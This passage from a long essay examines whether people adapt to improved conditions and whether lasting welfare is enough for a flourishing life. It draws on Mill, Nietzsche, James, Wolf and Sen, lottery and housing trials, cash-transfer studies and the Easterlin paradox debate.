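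A fixed set point would also keep people's happiness rankings roughly the same for decades. Luhmann and Intelisano cite an analysis in which stable influences account for 52 percent of the variation in life satisfaction, compared with 83 percent for personality traits. So happiness is fairly stable, but much less so than personality.

Diener and colleagues made five corrections to the treadmill theory:

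1. The baseline is not neutral. In about three quarters of the groups that one review covered, people reported more pleasant than unpleasant feelings overall. In the World Values Survey, 80 percent of people described themselves as very or quite happy.
2. Baselines differ from person to person, partly because of inborn temperament.
3. One person can have several baselines. Pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction do not always move together. In an Australian survey that followed people for eight years, changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage had a correlation of only 0.48.
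4. Baselines can change. In Germany, researchers compared people's average satisfaction in the first five years of a 17-year period with their average in the last five. It had changed significantly for 24 percent of them, and for 9 percent the change was about two standard deviations or more.
5. People adapt to the same event at different speeds and to different extents.

The first correction helps the argument from length most, since it means that fully adapted people usually feel better than neutral. The fourth bears on premise 2, that the gain from better conditions lasts. It shows that lasting change is possible, but not that better conditions produce lasting improvement. *Staying Happier* (Fritz, Walsh and Lyubomirsky, 2017) reports that most of the Germans whose satisfaction shifted became less satisfied.

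### Which events people get used to

The German figures come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households every year since 1984. Surveys like this are much better evidence than the 1978 study because they record how satisfied people were before something happened to them.

On average, Germans became more satisfied around the time they married and returned to their earlier level after about two years. A British survey of 10,300 people found much the same pattern, with the rise beginning before the wedding. Fritz and colleagues note that life satisfaction in similar Swiss data declined with age, so people who were only as satisfied as before marrying may still have been more satisfied than if they had stayed single. A return to the old level therefore does not always prove that a gain has disappeared.

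People also differ widely around the averages. Diener and colleagues report that the people who reacted most happily to marriage were still more satisfied many years later than before they married, while others became lastingly less satisfied. People who had been less satisfied beforehand gained more, perhaps because the happier ones already had plenty of company.

People who lost their jobs, by contrast, became less satisfied and on average never fully recovered, even after they found work again. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), by Clark, Diener, Georgellis and Lucas, used 20 years of the German panel to trace satisfaction before and after several events, and found little sign that men adapt to unemployment. Its results were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage and complete recovery from divorce, whereas Diener and colleagues, using the same panel, report a lasting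 loss after divorce. Conclusions about some events evidently depend on the statistical method, but the finding on unemployment holds under both methods.

Other evidence suggests that gains tend to fade faster than losses. Managers who changed jobs were more satisfied at first, but the improvement shrank within a year. People living near a new highway did not get used to the noise, and the share who thought they never would rose from 30 percent four months after it opened to 52 percent after 16 months. Diener and colleagues also found lasting losses after disability and, in most cases, widowhood. Some gains last, though, and some losses fade. In one study, people who had cosmetic surgery were still more satisfied with their lives a year later than people who had considered it and decided against it, although a year may be too short to detect adaptation.

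If people adapt more to gains than to losses, the kind of improvement matters a great deal. A society that removed noise, involuntary unemployment and chronic pain could expect the benefit to last, because people do not get used to these conditions. It would have less reason to expect lasting benefits from ever larger houses and better gadgets.

Why people adapt to some conditions and not others is still unclear. One theory is that conditions affect people for as long as they attract attention. Traffic noise keeps interrupting people, while they soon stop noticing a new possession. Fritz and colleagues describe two ways the effect of a gain can fade, using the example of someone who adopts a dog. First, the walks and games become routine and bring fewer moments of joy. Second, the owner comes to see having a dog as normal and wants something more. In the second case, the owner is no longer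 satisfied because their standards have risen, but their days may be as pleasant as before.

*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, a work of philosophical psychology, argues that social scientists have likened adaptation too closely to the way the senses adjust, and that judgment, coping strategies and people's surroundings also matter. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a tennis player who becomes paraplegic and might take up Scrabble. The loss of mobility then matters less, even if the player's feelings about being unable to play tennis haven't faded, because the player now cares about other things. This kind of adaptation depends on having something else worth doing.

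### What the adaptation view claims today

Few researchers now defend the original claim that people inevitably return to neutral. Headey, who helped develop set-point theory, later argued in *Set-Point Theory May Now Need Replacing* (2013) that people's life goals, religious practice and choice of activities can change their long-term well-being. Diener and colleagues call the strong form of the theory untenable but still think adaptation is powerful enough to explain why many circumstances have so little effect on happiness.

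The defensible version of the adaptation view is that people adapt to many changes, often within a year or two, but to some slowly or never. They tend to return toward a personal level of happiness that is usually pleasant and can change. This weakens the objection to premise 2, but the objection remains because even a large gain may mostly fade.

How much of a gain fades matters more than how quickly it fades. Suppose the reference level eventually absorbs 80 percent of the jump from 10 to 20, so that 2 of the 10 points last. The other 8 fade by half each period, as before, and add 16 points in all. Over 50 periods the jump is worth 16 + 100 = 116 points, compared with 20 under complete adaptation and 500 under none. Researchers who follow people for only two or three years could easily mistake this partial adaptation for complete adaptation, although the gain over a lifetime would be nearly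 six times as large.

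## The meaning view: welfare is not all that matters

Even if nobody in a society of abundance ever got used to it, defenders of the meaning view would deny premise 3, that lasting high welfare is enough for a flourishing life. Their argument has two steps:

1. People can have lastingly high welfare and still lack meaning in their lives.
2. A life that lacks meaning is not a flourishing life.

Therefore lasting high welfare is not enough for flourishing.

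Meaning here is the value a life gets from purpose, significance and connection to things that matter. Writers in this tradition usually argue that welfare is not all that matters by describing people who have everything reformers promise and still seem to lack something.

### Comfort without an aim

John Stuart Mill recounts in his *Autobiography* that he wanted to reform the world from the time he became a follower of Bentham as a teenager. He relied on this aim for his happiness because it could never be fully achieved. In the autumn of 1826, when he was 20 and in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted could happen at that instant, and he knew at once that he would not. If success would bring him no joy, he could see no reason to care about the work either, and he went through the winter doing his usual tasks out of habit.

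Mill came to think that the flaw in his life must be a flaw in life itself. He feared that if reformers succeeded and everyone were free and physically comfortable, people might stop enjoying their pleasures, because struggle and privation would no longer keep those pleasures fresh. This is close to the treadmill argument that Brickman and Campbell made 145 years later. He also worried that composers would run out of tunes, since the octave has only so many notes.

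Mill began to recover when he cried over a passage in a French writer's memoirs in which a boy promises to take his dead father's place in the family. Two years after the crisis began, Wordsworth's poems convinced him that some pleasures do not depend on struggle and would grow richer as society improved. He still believed that happiness is the goal of life, but he concluded that people reach it only by aiming at something else, such as other people's happiness or an art they pursue for its own sake.

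The crisis therefore supports the meaning view less than its fame suggests, because Mill changed his mind about how to become happy, not about whether happiness is what matters. He also could enjoy nothing when he gave his answer, and a depressed person's forecast is poor evidence of how a reformed society would feel. He wrote the story long afterward, and Austin's *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* compares the published text with a draft of 1853–54 and finds that Mill cut emotional passages about his father. The story does support the practical point that people who rely on one great aim for their happiness may need another if they achieve it.

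The last man, in Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), never has such a crisis. The prophet Zarathustra describes him to a crowd to shame them. Last men live longer than anyone before them and take great care of their health. They work only for entertainment, nobody is rich or poor, and each has a little pleasure for the day and another for the night. They say they have invented happiness, but they no longer know what love, creation or longing are. Zarathustra calls them contemptible because they aim at nothing beyond their own comfort and can no longer despise themselves, but the crowd begs him to turn them into last men.

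The speech relies on ridicule, so it gives a reader who sides with the crowd little reason to change their mind. It also blends comfort with conformity. All last men want the same things, and anyone who feels differently goes to the asylum voluntarily, but a rich and healthy society need not be like that. Zarathustra is also less concerned with what is good for the people he addresses than with the overman, the higher being to which he thinks humans are a bridge. A reader can dislike the last man's life without accepting that standard.

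The psychologist and philosopher William James thought he had seen a real example of such a society. In a talk printed in his *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), he describes the summer assembly at Chautauqua Lake in New York State, a town of many thousands with a college, model schools, a chorus of 700 and daily lectures. It had no poverty, drunkenness or crime. He went for a day out of curiosity and stayed for a week. When he left, he was astonished to feel relieved, and complained of "this atrocious harmlessness of all things". He decided that the place lacked strain and danger, and that its ideals had been achieved so completely that no sign of the struggle for them remained.

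James's account is evidence of one visitor's mood at the end of a week's holiday. He did not report what the residents felt, and he later granted that many of them must have had struggles he could not see.

### What effort needs

James soon revised his diagnosis. From the train to Buffalo he saw a man working high up on an iron building frame, and realized that the courage he had missed was all around him, on freight trains, in mines and among firemen. For a while he agreed with Tolstoy, who thought that peasants and laborers understood the meaning of life better than educated people did.

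He changed his mind again after reading a report by Walter Wyckoff, who had taken a job as an unskilled laborer demolishing buildings at West Point. Wyckoff found that the men took no pride in the work and longed only for the signal to stop. James asked what made these lives so barren. He ruled out dirt, because the polar explorer Nansen got dirtier, and poverty and drudgery, because people admire missionaries for accepting them. He concluded that most of the men endured all this for no ideal, only for a meal, a bed and a glass of beer.

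James defines an ideal as something a person consciously conceives and finds new. Staying out of the gutter can be an absorbing ideal for one person, while another never thinks about it. Ideals alone are not enough, because idle dreamers have plenty of them. A life becomes significant when someone pursues an ideal with courage and endurance.

This account supports critics of abundance less than the Chautauqua story suggests. James thought people could combine ideals with effort under any conditions, and he told his audience that redistributing wealth would make no real difference to their descendants' lives. If he was right, abundance neither destroys nor supplies meaning. But his view is hard to reconcile with the example of Wyckoff's gang, because men who must sell their labor each day or go hungry have far less chance to pursue an ideal than people with savings and free evenings.

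### Why pleasure alone does not supply meaning

The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, offers a more exact theory. She begins with things people do out of love rather than for their own benefit or out of duty, such as spending a depressing hour with a sick brother or sitting up all night to sew a daughter's Halloween costume. People can love philosophy, music or a garden in much the same way. In her view, a life has meaning to the extent that a person loves things worthy of love and actively engages with them, for example by creating, protecting or promoting them.

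Someone with an endless supply of intense pleasures, such as roller coaster rides and hot fudge sundaes, could still feel that something was missing. Hedonists can answer that the missing thing is another pleasant feeling, the fulfillment people get from doing what they love. Wolf agrees that fulfillment is a great good, and notes that people put up with much stress and pain to get it, but she denies that the feeling is all that matters.

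Wolf's main example comes from Richard Taylor. In Greek myth, the gods make Sisyphus forever push a stone up a hill, and it always rolls back down. Taylor imagined that they take pity on him and inject him with something that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thought this would make his life very good, and a hedonist should agree. Wolf points out that his efforts still achieve nothing. She also asks how anyone could find stone rolling fulfilling. Either Sisyphus sees something in it that is not there, or the drug has dulled his mind too much for him to notice how pointless it is. Both would leave him worse off in at least one respect. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they choose, raises a similar doubt about whether pleasure is enough for a good life.

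Wolf accepts that people may disagree about whether the injection makes Sisyphus better off overall. Her argument requires only that his life still lacks something.

Doing something worthwhile is not enough for a meaningful life either. Suppose Sisyphus's rolling stone scares off vultures that would otherwise spread disease in a nearby town. If he neither knows nor cares, this does not make his life more meaningful. An assembly-line worker may know that the product is useful but take no pride in making it, and reasonably feel that the job lacks meaning.

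### Who decides what is worthwhile

Wolf also doubts that a woman whose life revolves around her goldfish, or a man who copies out *War and Peace* by hand, has a meaningful life, however fulfilled they feel. She says that nobody in particular gets to decide which lives are meaningful. Anyone can join the discussion, and all such judgments are tentative. She is inclined to assume that almost anything many people have valued for a long time has some value.

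She admits that she has no theory of objective value that satisfies her. An activity cannot be worthwhile merely because a group values it, since whole societies have been wrong about art and morals. Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, argues that examples like the goldfish owner do not show that meaning requires objective value. Readers may find the owner's life empty because of what they themselves care about. James thought outsiders rarely see what makes another person's life matter to that person, and should be slow to call it meaningless.

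The first step was that people can have high welfare without meaning, and these doubts weaken it most in ordinary cases. Almost everyone can agree that a happy Sisyphus lacks something important, but it is much harder to say this of a contented pensioner who gardens and plays cards. The argument shows that happiness does not guarantee meaning, but not how many people in a comfortable society would be happy without it.

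The second step, that a life without meaning is not flourishing, is true by definition if flourishing includes meaning. Wolf's reason for including it is that people want their lives to be worthwhile from a point of view other than their own, partly because they do not want to be alone. An artist whom everyone scorns may keep going on the thought that others will one day see the value of the work. Feeling that one's life is worthwhile is not enough to satisfy this wish, just as a lonely man does not gain friends by imagining them. Wolf considers the wish very common but not universal, and her reason is weaker for anyone who does not have it.

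### Contentment with deprivation

Contentment is also an unreliable guide because people who have too little can get used to it. In one of the economist Amartya Sen's examples, Annapurna can give work to only one of three people who need it. One of them, Rogini, has a chronic illness that the wages would allow her to cure. She is not the poorest of the three. Nor is she the unhappiest, because she has been deprived all her life and has learned that a young woman should not complain. If Annapurna hired the unhappiest person, she would pass over Rogini, whom the job might help most. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, rejects utility, meaning pleasure or the satisfaction of desires, as the measure of how well people live.

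Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, explains how desires can shrink in this way. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because it cannot have them, yet if satisfying desires is all that counts, keeping them from the fox does it no harm. Elster calls such desires adaptive preferences and doubts that they can justify the arrangement that produced them. If desires adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, and a government could not choose between policies by how well they satisfy desires.

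Adjusting one's desires can be reasonable. The paralyzed tennis player who takes up Scrabble may have found something else worth doing, and a Buddhist may give up a desire on purpose. Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, notes that the process Elster describes is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. But it can be hard for an observer to tell that process from a sensible change of mind.

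Adaptive preferences also count against the adaptation view. Suppose Rogini gets the job and the cure, and a year later is only as cheerful as before. A survey of her mood would show no lasting gain, yet she is no longer ill. Similarly, people who have got used to poverty may still be undernourished and die young, so adapting to poverty does not make it harmless. This supports premise 2, that the gain from better conditions lasts, if defenders of the welfare view stop measuring welfare by feelings alone.

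The argument from adaptation gives less support to the meaning view. Rogini's cheerfulness hides a lack of health, which a society of abundance would supply. To make the same argument about purpose, a critic would have to show that contented but aimless people have adapted to a deprivation. Rogini would surely take a cure if offered one, but a happy idler offered a demanding purpose might decline it, fully understanding what it involved. The critic would then need another reason to think the idler was missing out.

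### Is meaning part of welfare?

The main reply to the meaning view accepts much of this but denies that it shows anything besides welfare matters. If meaning is on the objective list of goods that makes up welfare, the contented Sisyphus has low welfare in one important respect, and premise 3 survives. On this reply, Wolf is objecting to hedonism. She largely agrees, since she counts meaning as part of a person's enlightened self-interest.

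The dispute then shifts to premise 1, and welfare becomes harder to add up. Wolf asks whether someone who adopts a child with severe disabilities, or moves to a war zone to help its victims, is better off than someone with an easier but less meaningful life. She thinks there may be no answer. If so, no single score can rank the two lives, and totals such as happy life years leave out meaning, which may not be measurable on the same scale.

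Another disagreement would remain even if we had a complete list of what is good for a person. The adoptive mother may not care whether she is better off, because her reasons concern the child. Wolf agrees with Camus that something worth living for can also be worth dying for, and a person who dies for a cause gives up years of welfare. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* interprets Wolf as requiring that a meaningful life do some good beyond the person living it.

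A defender of the welfare view can count most of that good as the welfare of others, such as the child's. But Wolf also counts creating art, adding to knowledge and preserving a beautiful landscape as worthwhile, even when they do not obviously improve any person's or animal's life. If she is right, some things matter apart from anyone's welfare, and a society with happy and fulfilled citizens could still be worse for having let its forests or its music disappear. People who think forests and music matter only because of the creatures who benefit from them will disagree, and further facts about human happiness cannot settle the question.

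### Praise of struggle from people who can leave it

Another reply is that James and Wyckoff did not have to live the hard lives they wrote about. James called himself "a professor drawing a full salary" when he described his relief at leaving Chautauqua, and he was free to return to a safe and interesting job. Wyckoff chose to work as a laborer for a time, but the men he worked with needed the wages to eat. James also quotes the preacher Phillips Brooks in praise of poverty, including Brooks's admission that such words may sound like mockery.

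James grants part of the objection when he calls his first reaction the view of a remote spectator, and when he says that nobody should be willing to stay permanently in lives like those of Wyckoff's gang. This is a good reason to reject any suggestion that hardship benefits people who cannot escape it, but it does not refute the claim that people need demanding aims. A doctor may find great meaning in fighting cholera, but nobody should bring cholera back to give doctors that meaning. It is harder to say whether enough worthwhile aims would remain once most necessary work had gone.

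Wolf considers a related charge, that only the comfortable middle class worries about meaning. She grants that people struggling for food or shelter may have no time for it, but sees no reason to dismiss a concern because it appears only after more urgent needs are met. Many people live meaningful lives without thinking about meaning. Poverty or oppression keeps others from such lives by denying them the freedom and leisure to pursue what they would love. For them, abundance would remove an obstacle to meaning. It would not help everyone, since some people find it hard to love anything in the right way, and nobody can become interested in something just by deciding to.

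## Whether gains in money and housing last

The welfare view and the adaptation view differ on premise 2, that the gain from better conditions lasts. Surveys such as the German panel follow people through changes in their lives, but those changes rarely come by chance. People whose incomes rise may also be healthier or more ambitious than people whose incomes don't, and that alone could make them more satisfied ten years later. The cleanest evidence comes from places where a lottery decided who gained.

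### Swedish lottery winners

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. In a subscription lottery, they compared each large winner with players of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets that month and had not won a large prize. In a scratch-card lottery, winners drew the size of their prize on a television show, so they compared people who had drawn different amounts under the same rules. Within each group, only luck determined who got more. The prizes totaled $277 million after tax, and most of the information comes from prizes between $100,000 and $800,000.

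The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, so it did not prompt winners to think about their luck when they rated their lives. The researchers also published their analysis plan before receiving any answers, which kept them from searching the data for a striking result. The table gives the effect of each $100,000 won, with the 95 percent confidence interval as the range.

| Question | Effect (SD) | Range (SD) | Effect (points) |
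|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life, 0 to 10 | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 | 0.07 |
| Happiness, 0 to 10 | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 | 0.03 |
| Satisfaction with finances, 1 to 6 | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 | 0.09 |
| Mental health in the past two weeks, 12 to 48 | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 | 0.07 |

Winning the lottery made people more satisfied with their lives and finances, but it may not have affected their happiness or mental health. Even the clear effects were small. Using German data on commuters, Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that winning $100,000 has about the same effect as shortening a daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes.

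A $100,000 prize would pay a winner about $6,000 a year for 20 years. When the researchers treated prizes as income in this way, the money did about as much for life satisfaction as the ordinary correlation between income and satisfaction predicts, but only about a third as much for happiness and mental health. Their figures imply that doubling a household's long-run income would raise life satisfaction by about half a point.

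The gain in life satisfaction did not appear to fade. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.058 SD, more than the average for all winners. Only the effect on satisfaction with finances was smaller for people who had won longer ago. Luck did not determine when people won, so early and late winners may differ in other ways, but these figures are very hard to reconcile with complete adaptation of life satisfaction. The result for happiness is more compatible with the adaptation view, and it is close to the 1978 lottery study's result of 0.014 SD per $100,000.

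The survey included nobody who had won within the previous five years, so it cannot show whether winners were much more satisfied at first. The 0.037 SD gain may be what remained of a larger one.

The gain lasted partly because the money lasted. Earlier research on the same lotteries found that winners spent their prizes slowly, cut their working hours only a little and put much of the money into low-risk investments. Their extra wealth was still detectable well over a decade later. When Lindqvist and colleagues held satisfaction with finances constant, the effect on life satisfaction shrank by 73 percent, which suggests that the prizes worked mostly by making people feel better about their finances. This evidence is limited, because people who like their lives may also rate their finances more generously.

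### Houses in Latin American slums

The Swedes were comfortable by world standards before they won. Some theorists, including Veenhoven, had expected that people would not adapt to a gain that meets a basic need such as shelter. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, tested this idea in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay with the help of TECHO, a Latin American charity that builds simple houses for families in slums.

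Many of these families lived on dirt floors behind walls of cardboard, tin and plastic. A TECHO house has 18 square meters of space, insulated walls, a tin roof and a raised floor that keeps out damp and floods, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. It costs less than $1,000, of which the family pays a tenth. TECHO could not afford to build for everyone, so it drew lots among 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements and offered houses to 57 percent of them. More than 85 percent of those families got one, and the rest could not afford their share. The comparison is between all families offered a house and all those not offered one, so the families who could not pay do not distort it.

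TECHO also could not build everywhere at once, which allowed the researchers to measure whether gains in satisfaction faded. It built in 29 settlements first and in 45 later, and interviewers then visited all the settlements in a country at the same time. By then, families in the first group had had their houses for 24 months on average, and families in the second for 16 months. Within each settlement, Galiani and colleagues compared the satisfaction of families who had won the draw with that of families who had lost it. A flood or a new road would affect both groups alike, so it would not show up in this difference. They then compared the difference at 16 months with the difference at 24 months.

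Among households not offered a house, 53 percent were satisfied or very satisfied with their quality of life. The offer of a house raised that share by 20 percentage points after 16 months but by only 8 points after 24 months, so about 60 percent of the gain had disappeared. On the full four-step scale, the gain fell by about half, from 0.48 to 0.25 SD. The gains in satisfaction with the walls, the roof and the protection from rain shrank in much the same way. The remaining gain in satisfaction with quality of life was still large, and Galiani and colleagues equate it with the gap between slum households whose monthly incomes differ by $125 per person, in a population with an average of $55.

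The researchers also looked for other reasons satisfaction might have dropped. The houses had not fallen apart, although the walls may have worsened slightly. Winners' incomes and working hours did not differ from losers' in either the first or the later settlements. Families who had been better off than their neighbors adapted as much as the others, which counts against the idea that the gain came only from rising in local status. Adaptation remains the most plausible explanation for the drop.

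The evidence for the 60 percent figure is weaker than the evidence that the houses helped at all. TECHO chose households by lottery, but the order in which settlements got houses depended on how soon volunteers finished a census of each one (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga 2017, trial registry entry). Reassuringly, 27 percent of households in both groups of settlements were satisfied with their quality of life before the building, but settlements with quicker volunteers might still differ in unrecorded ways. The estimate of the 12-point drop is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 22 points, and of the three countries, only Mexico has a drop that is statistically significant by itself.

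The question about quality of life has two problems. In El Salvador, a fault in data collection left many losers without an answer to it, and the researchers entered "satisfied" for 84 of them. Without those entries, the gain falls from 26 points to 10, so the share that faded is nearly the same. The appendix also describes the question as one about the family's quality of life "in that house". People may get used to a house faster when they rate their life in it than when they judge their lives as a whole.

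Two measurements also cannot show what happened to the gain afterward. The forecast in the registry entry is that the whole gain would vanish after 28 months, based on a model in which it decays by 20 percent a month. A straight line through the two measurements gives a similar date, 29 months. If the gain instead shrank by the same proportion every month, the measurements imply a rate of about 11 percent, which would leave 5 of the original 20 points at 28 months. The gain could also have leveled off at 8 points. Nobody went back to the same families later in the trial, so the data fit all three possibilities.

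### Cash payments

Unlike a house, cash can be spent on whatever people need most at the time, so its effects on poor people are a useful comparison. Researchers have also studied these effects far more often than those of housing.

McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers*, combined 45 studies of 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After two years on average, recipients scored 0.13 SD higher on subjective well-being and 0.07 SD higher on mental health than people who had not received cash. Larger payments had larger effects. Results varied by program, and trials of large one-time payments by the charity GiveDirectly in East Africa found gains in subjective well-being of 0.07 to 0.24 SD.

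A working-paper version of the review, *Cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2020), estimated that the effect shrinks by about 0.02 SD a year. The average effect in that version was 0.10 SD after two years, so at that rate it would take about another five years to disappear. The effect in the housing trial faded much faster. The estimate depends partly on comparing programs of different ages, though, and McGuire and colleagues called for more studies that follow people for five years or longer.

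A decline in the effect of cash is also ambiguous. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers* (2025) summarizes the review as finding that the benefits declined after the payments ended. A family that loses its monthly payment is poorer again, so even someone who rejects the adaptation view would expect it to be less happy.

The largest recent American trial avoids this problem because researchers surveyed participants while the money was still arriving. From November 2020 to October 2023, the nonprofit research group OpenResearch and its partners gave 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 $1,000 a month, and 2,000 others $50 a month. The participants' household income had averaged about $30,000 a year, so the larger payments added about 40 percent.

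In *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), recipients were less stressed and less distressed than the comparison group in the first year, with a difference in stress of almost 0.1 SD. By the second year, there was no significant difference. In the third year, recipients reported slightly more stress than the comparison group, though this may be chance. Over the whole trial, with later years given more weight, the researchers could rule out an improvement of more than 0.028 SD in their combined index of mental health.

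Adaptation may explain part of this fading, but we cannot tell from the trial how much. Recipients' access to food changed in the same way. They were much better able to afford food than the comparison group in the first year, but no better able by the end. Getting used to having enough to eat would not make people report running out of food, so recipients' circumstances had probably changed. Miller and colleagues point out that recipients paid more in rent and had higher debt payments, while their savings net of debt hardly grew. They suggest that recipients may have had trouble keeping up these payments as the end of the program approached. The first year also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a steady payment may have been worth more than usual.

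The trial's early papers also do not cover the years after the payments. *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024), a summary by University of Chicago Urban Labs, whose staff supported the trial, notes that these papers do not address long-term outcomes and that data collection was continuing.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the Swedish and American results comes from what the researchers measured. Money improves how people rate their lives more than how they feel. In Sweden the estimated effect on life satisfaction was more than twice the effect on happiness, and in the cash studies the effect on subjective well-being was nearly twice the effect on mental health. Miller and colleagues measured stress, distress, anxiety and depression, the outcomes that money changed least elsewhere. Recipients might have rated their lives higher without feeling calmer. But this cannot explain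 the housing trial, where the gains in how people rated their lives also faded.

How long the benefit lasts probably depends on the type of gain. A house stays the same, and after two years the family is used to its dry floor. Savings can pay for a car repair one year and a daughter's wedding ten years later, and they give the family less to worry about in between. The question asked in the housing trial may also have drawn people's attention to their houses. Galiani and colleagues cite a study of Germans who were still more satisfied with their housing five years after moving to better homes, but the move had not made them more satisfied with their lives.

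The gains from better housing sometimes last, however. Galiani and colleagues also cite Moving to Opportunity, an American program that helped randomly chosen poor families leave very poor neighborhoods. After 10 to 15 years, adults who lived in less poor neighborhoods because of the program still reported higher well-being. A new neighborhood may change who people meet and whether they are afraid to go out, and they may get used to these changes less easily than to a better house.

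Poor people gain far more from a given sum. A house that cost less than $1,000 raised satisfaction by 0.25 SD after two years, nearly seven times the long-run effect of $100,000 in Sweden. The ratio is rough because the two studies used different questions. In a review of economic programs, Romero et al. (2021) found an average effect of 0.115 SD in low- and middle-income countries and 0.067 SD in rich ones, partly because the most effective kinds of program were more common in poorer countries. The housing trial suggests that poverty makes gains larger but doesn't stop them from fading.

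This pattern is a reason to end poverty and to expect little from further wealth. Moving people out of shacks helps them a great deal even after they have adapted to the move, while large sums of money produce small gains in a country like Sweden.

Some earlier results differ because the studies were too small, and studies that small cannot show whether a gain lasts. A Swedish study from 2005, with 626 winners and an average prize of $5,600, implies that $100,000 would improve mental health by 0.28 SD, about 20 times the later estimate. A British study with 137 winners implies an improvement of almost 3 SD, which is implausibly large. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that if the true effect were 0.044 SD, the highest value that fits their own data, the 2005 study would have had a 6.5 percent chance of reaching statistical significance. A significant result would have overstated the effect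 almost sevenfold on average and had the wrong sign 16 percent of the time.

Timing may explain most of the remaining difference between the findings. The housing trial covers months 16 to 24, while the Swedish survey starts at year 5. If people adapt to more than half of a gain in the first two or three years and then stop, researchers will correctly find rapid fading early on and a small, steady gain later. Partial adaptation fits the evidence better than complete adaptation or none, but nobody has yet followed the same people through the whole process.

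### What would settle the question

A decisive study would give a randomly chosen group of people a permanent improvement and survey everyone beforehand, then after one, two, three, five and ten years. Each time, researchers would ask people to rate their life as a whole and to report how they felt the previous day, since the two could change differently. They would also record income, debts and the condition of the house, to distinguish people who have got used to a gain from people who have lost it. If some places had to receive the improvement later than others, researchers should choose the order at random, which would remove the main weakness of the housing trial. People may also use the rating scale differently as their lives improve, so researchers would need to include questions that check for this.

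In rich countries such a study would be very expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.037 SD with a single survey, researchers would need two groups of about 11,500 people. Giving everyone in one group $100,000 would cost more than a billion dollars. Surveying people both before and after the gain would reduce the number needed, but not enough to make the study cheap, so researchers rely on lotteries that other people pay for. Detecting an effect of 0.25 SD, like that of the houses after two years, takes only about 250 people in each group. A ten-year trial among poor families is therefore affordable, although its results might not apply to people who already have plenty.

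Neither a lottery nor even a perfect trial of this kind can show whether well-being rises when a whole country grows richer, which matters for an ideal society. A lottery winner becomes richer than before and also richer than other people, and Lindqvist and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two effects. Any part of the gain that depends on comparison would shrink if everyone grew richer together. The evidence on cash is mildly encouraging, since McGuire and colleagues found no significant harm to the well-being of recipients' neighbors who received nothing. But those payments were modest and went to people in poverty.

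## Whether nations have become happier, or have changed how they answer

Economists compare national surveys from different decades to find out whether people become happier when a whole country grows richer. Richard Easterlin made the first such comparison in 1974. He found that Americans' reported happiness had risen and fallen since the 1940s with little sign of a lasting increase, although the country had become much richer.

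Easterlin and O'Connor define the paradox in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020). At any one time, richer people report more happiness than poorer people in the same country, and people in richer countries report more than people in poorer ones. Over the long run, however, happiness does not rise faster in countries whose incomes grow faster. Happiness here means people's ratings of their lives as a whole, such as the Cantril ladder and life satisfaction.

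The paradox can hold even if happiness rises. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, reported well-being has risen in recent decades, but no more in countries whose economies grew more. In many rich countries the average has barely moved. The paradox concerns only long-run trends. In the short run, happiness rises and falls with income. American happiness, for example, fell to its lowest level on record in the recession of 2007–09, then improved with the economy.

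### The dispute over growth

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers are the best-known critics of the Easterlin paradox. Their *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008) analyzed many datasets spanning several decades and found a clear link between average well-being and GDP per person across countries, and no income level beyond which the link disappears. According to Wikipedia's article *Easterlin paradox*, they think the paradox rests mainly on Easterlin's failure to find statistically significant relationships. An analysis of a small or noisy dataset can easily miss a relationship that exists.

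Japan's surveys go back to 1958, and average satisfaction seems hardly to have changed while the country became rich. But the survey agency changed the question several times, and averages from different versions cannot simply be compared. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Stevenson & Wolfers (2008)* lists an analysis of about 100,000 Japanese adults that allows for each change of wording. Our World in Data accepts this explanation for Japan, noting that satisfaction and income rose together as long as the wording stayed the same. For the United States, its explanation is instead that much of the growth did not reach the typical household.

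In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin replies that his critics mix short-run changes with long-run trends. The most important case is the former communist countries of Eastern Europe, whose economies collapsed around 1990 and then slowly recovered. In many of them, happiness surveys began only after the worst was over. Income and happiness both rose strongly during the recovery, so including these countries makes growth appear to raise happiness. Yet among them, happiness did not recover any faster where the economy grew fastest.

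Easterlin and O'Connor therefore leave them out of the main test. In the remaining 54 countries of the World and European Values Surveys, with 28 years of data on average, growth and happiness are not significantly related. The estimate implies that a country whose annual growth rate is one percentage point higher would need 1,000 years to gain one extra point of happiness. The estimate for 96 countries in the Gallup World Poll, with 14 years of data on average, implies 500 years.

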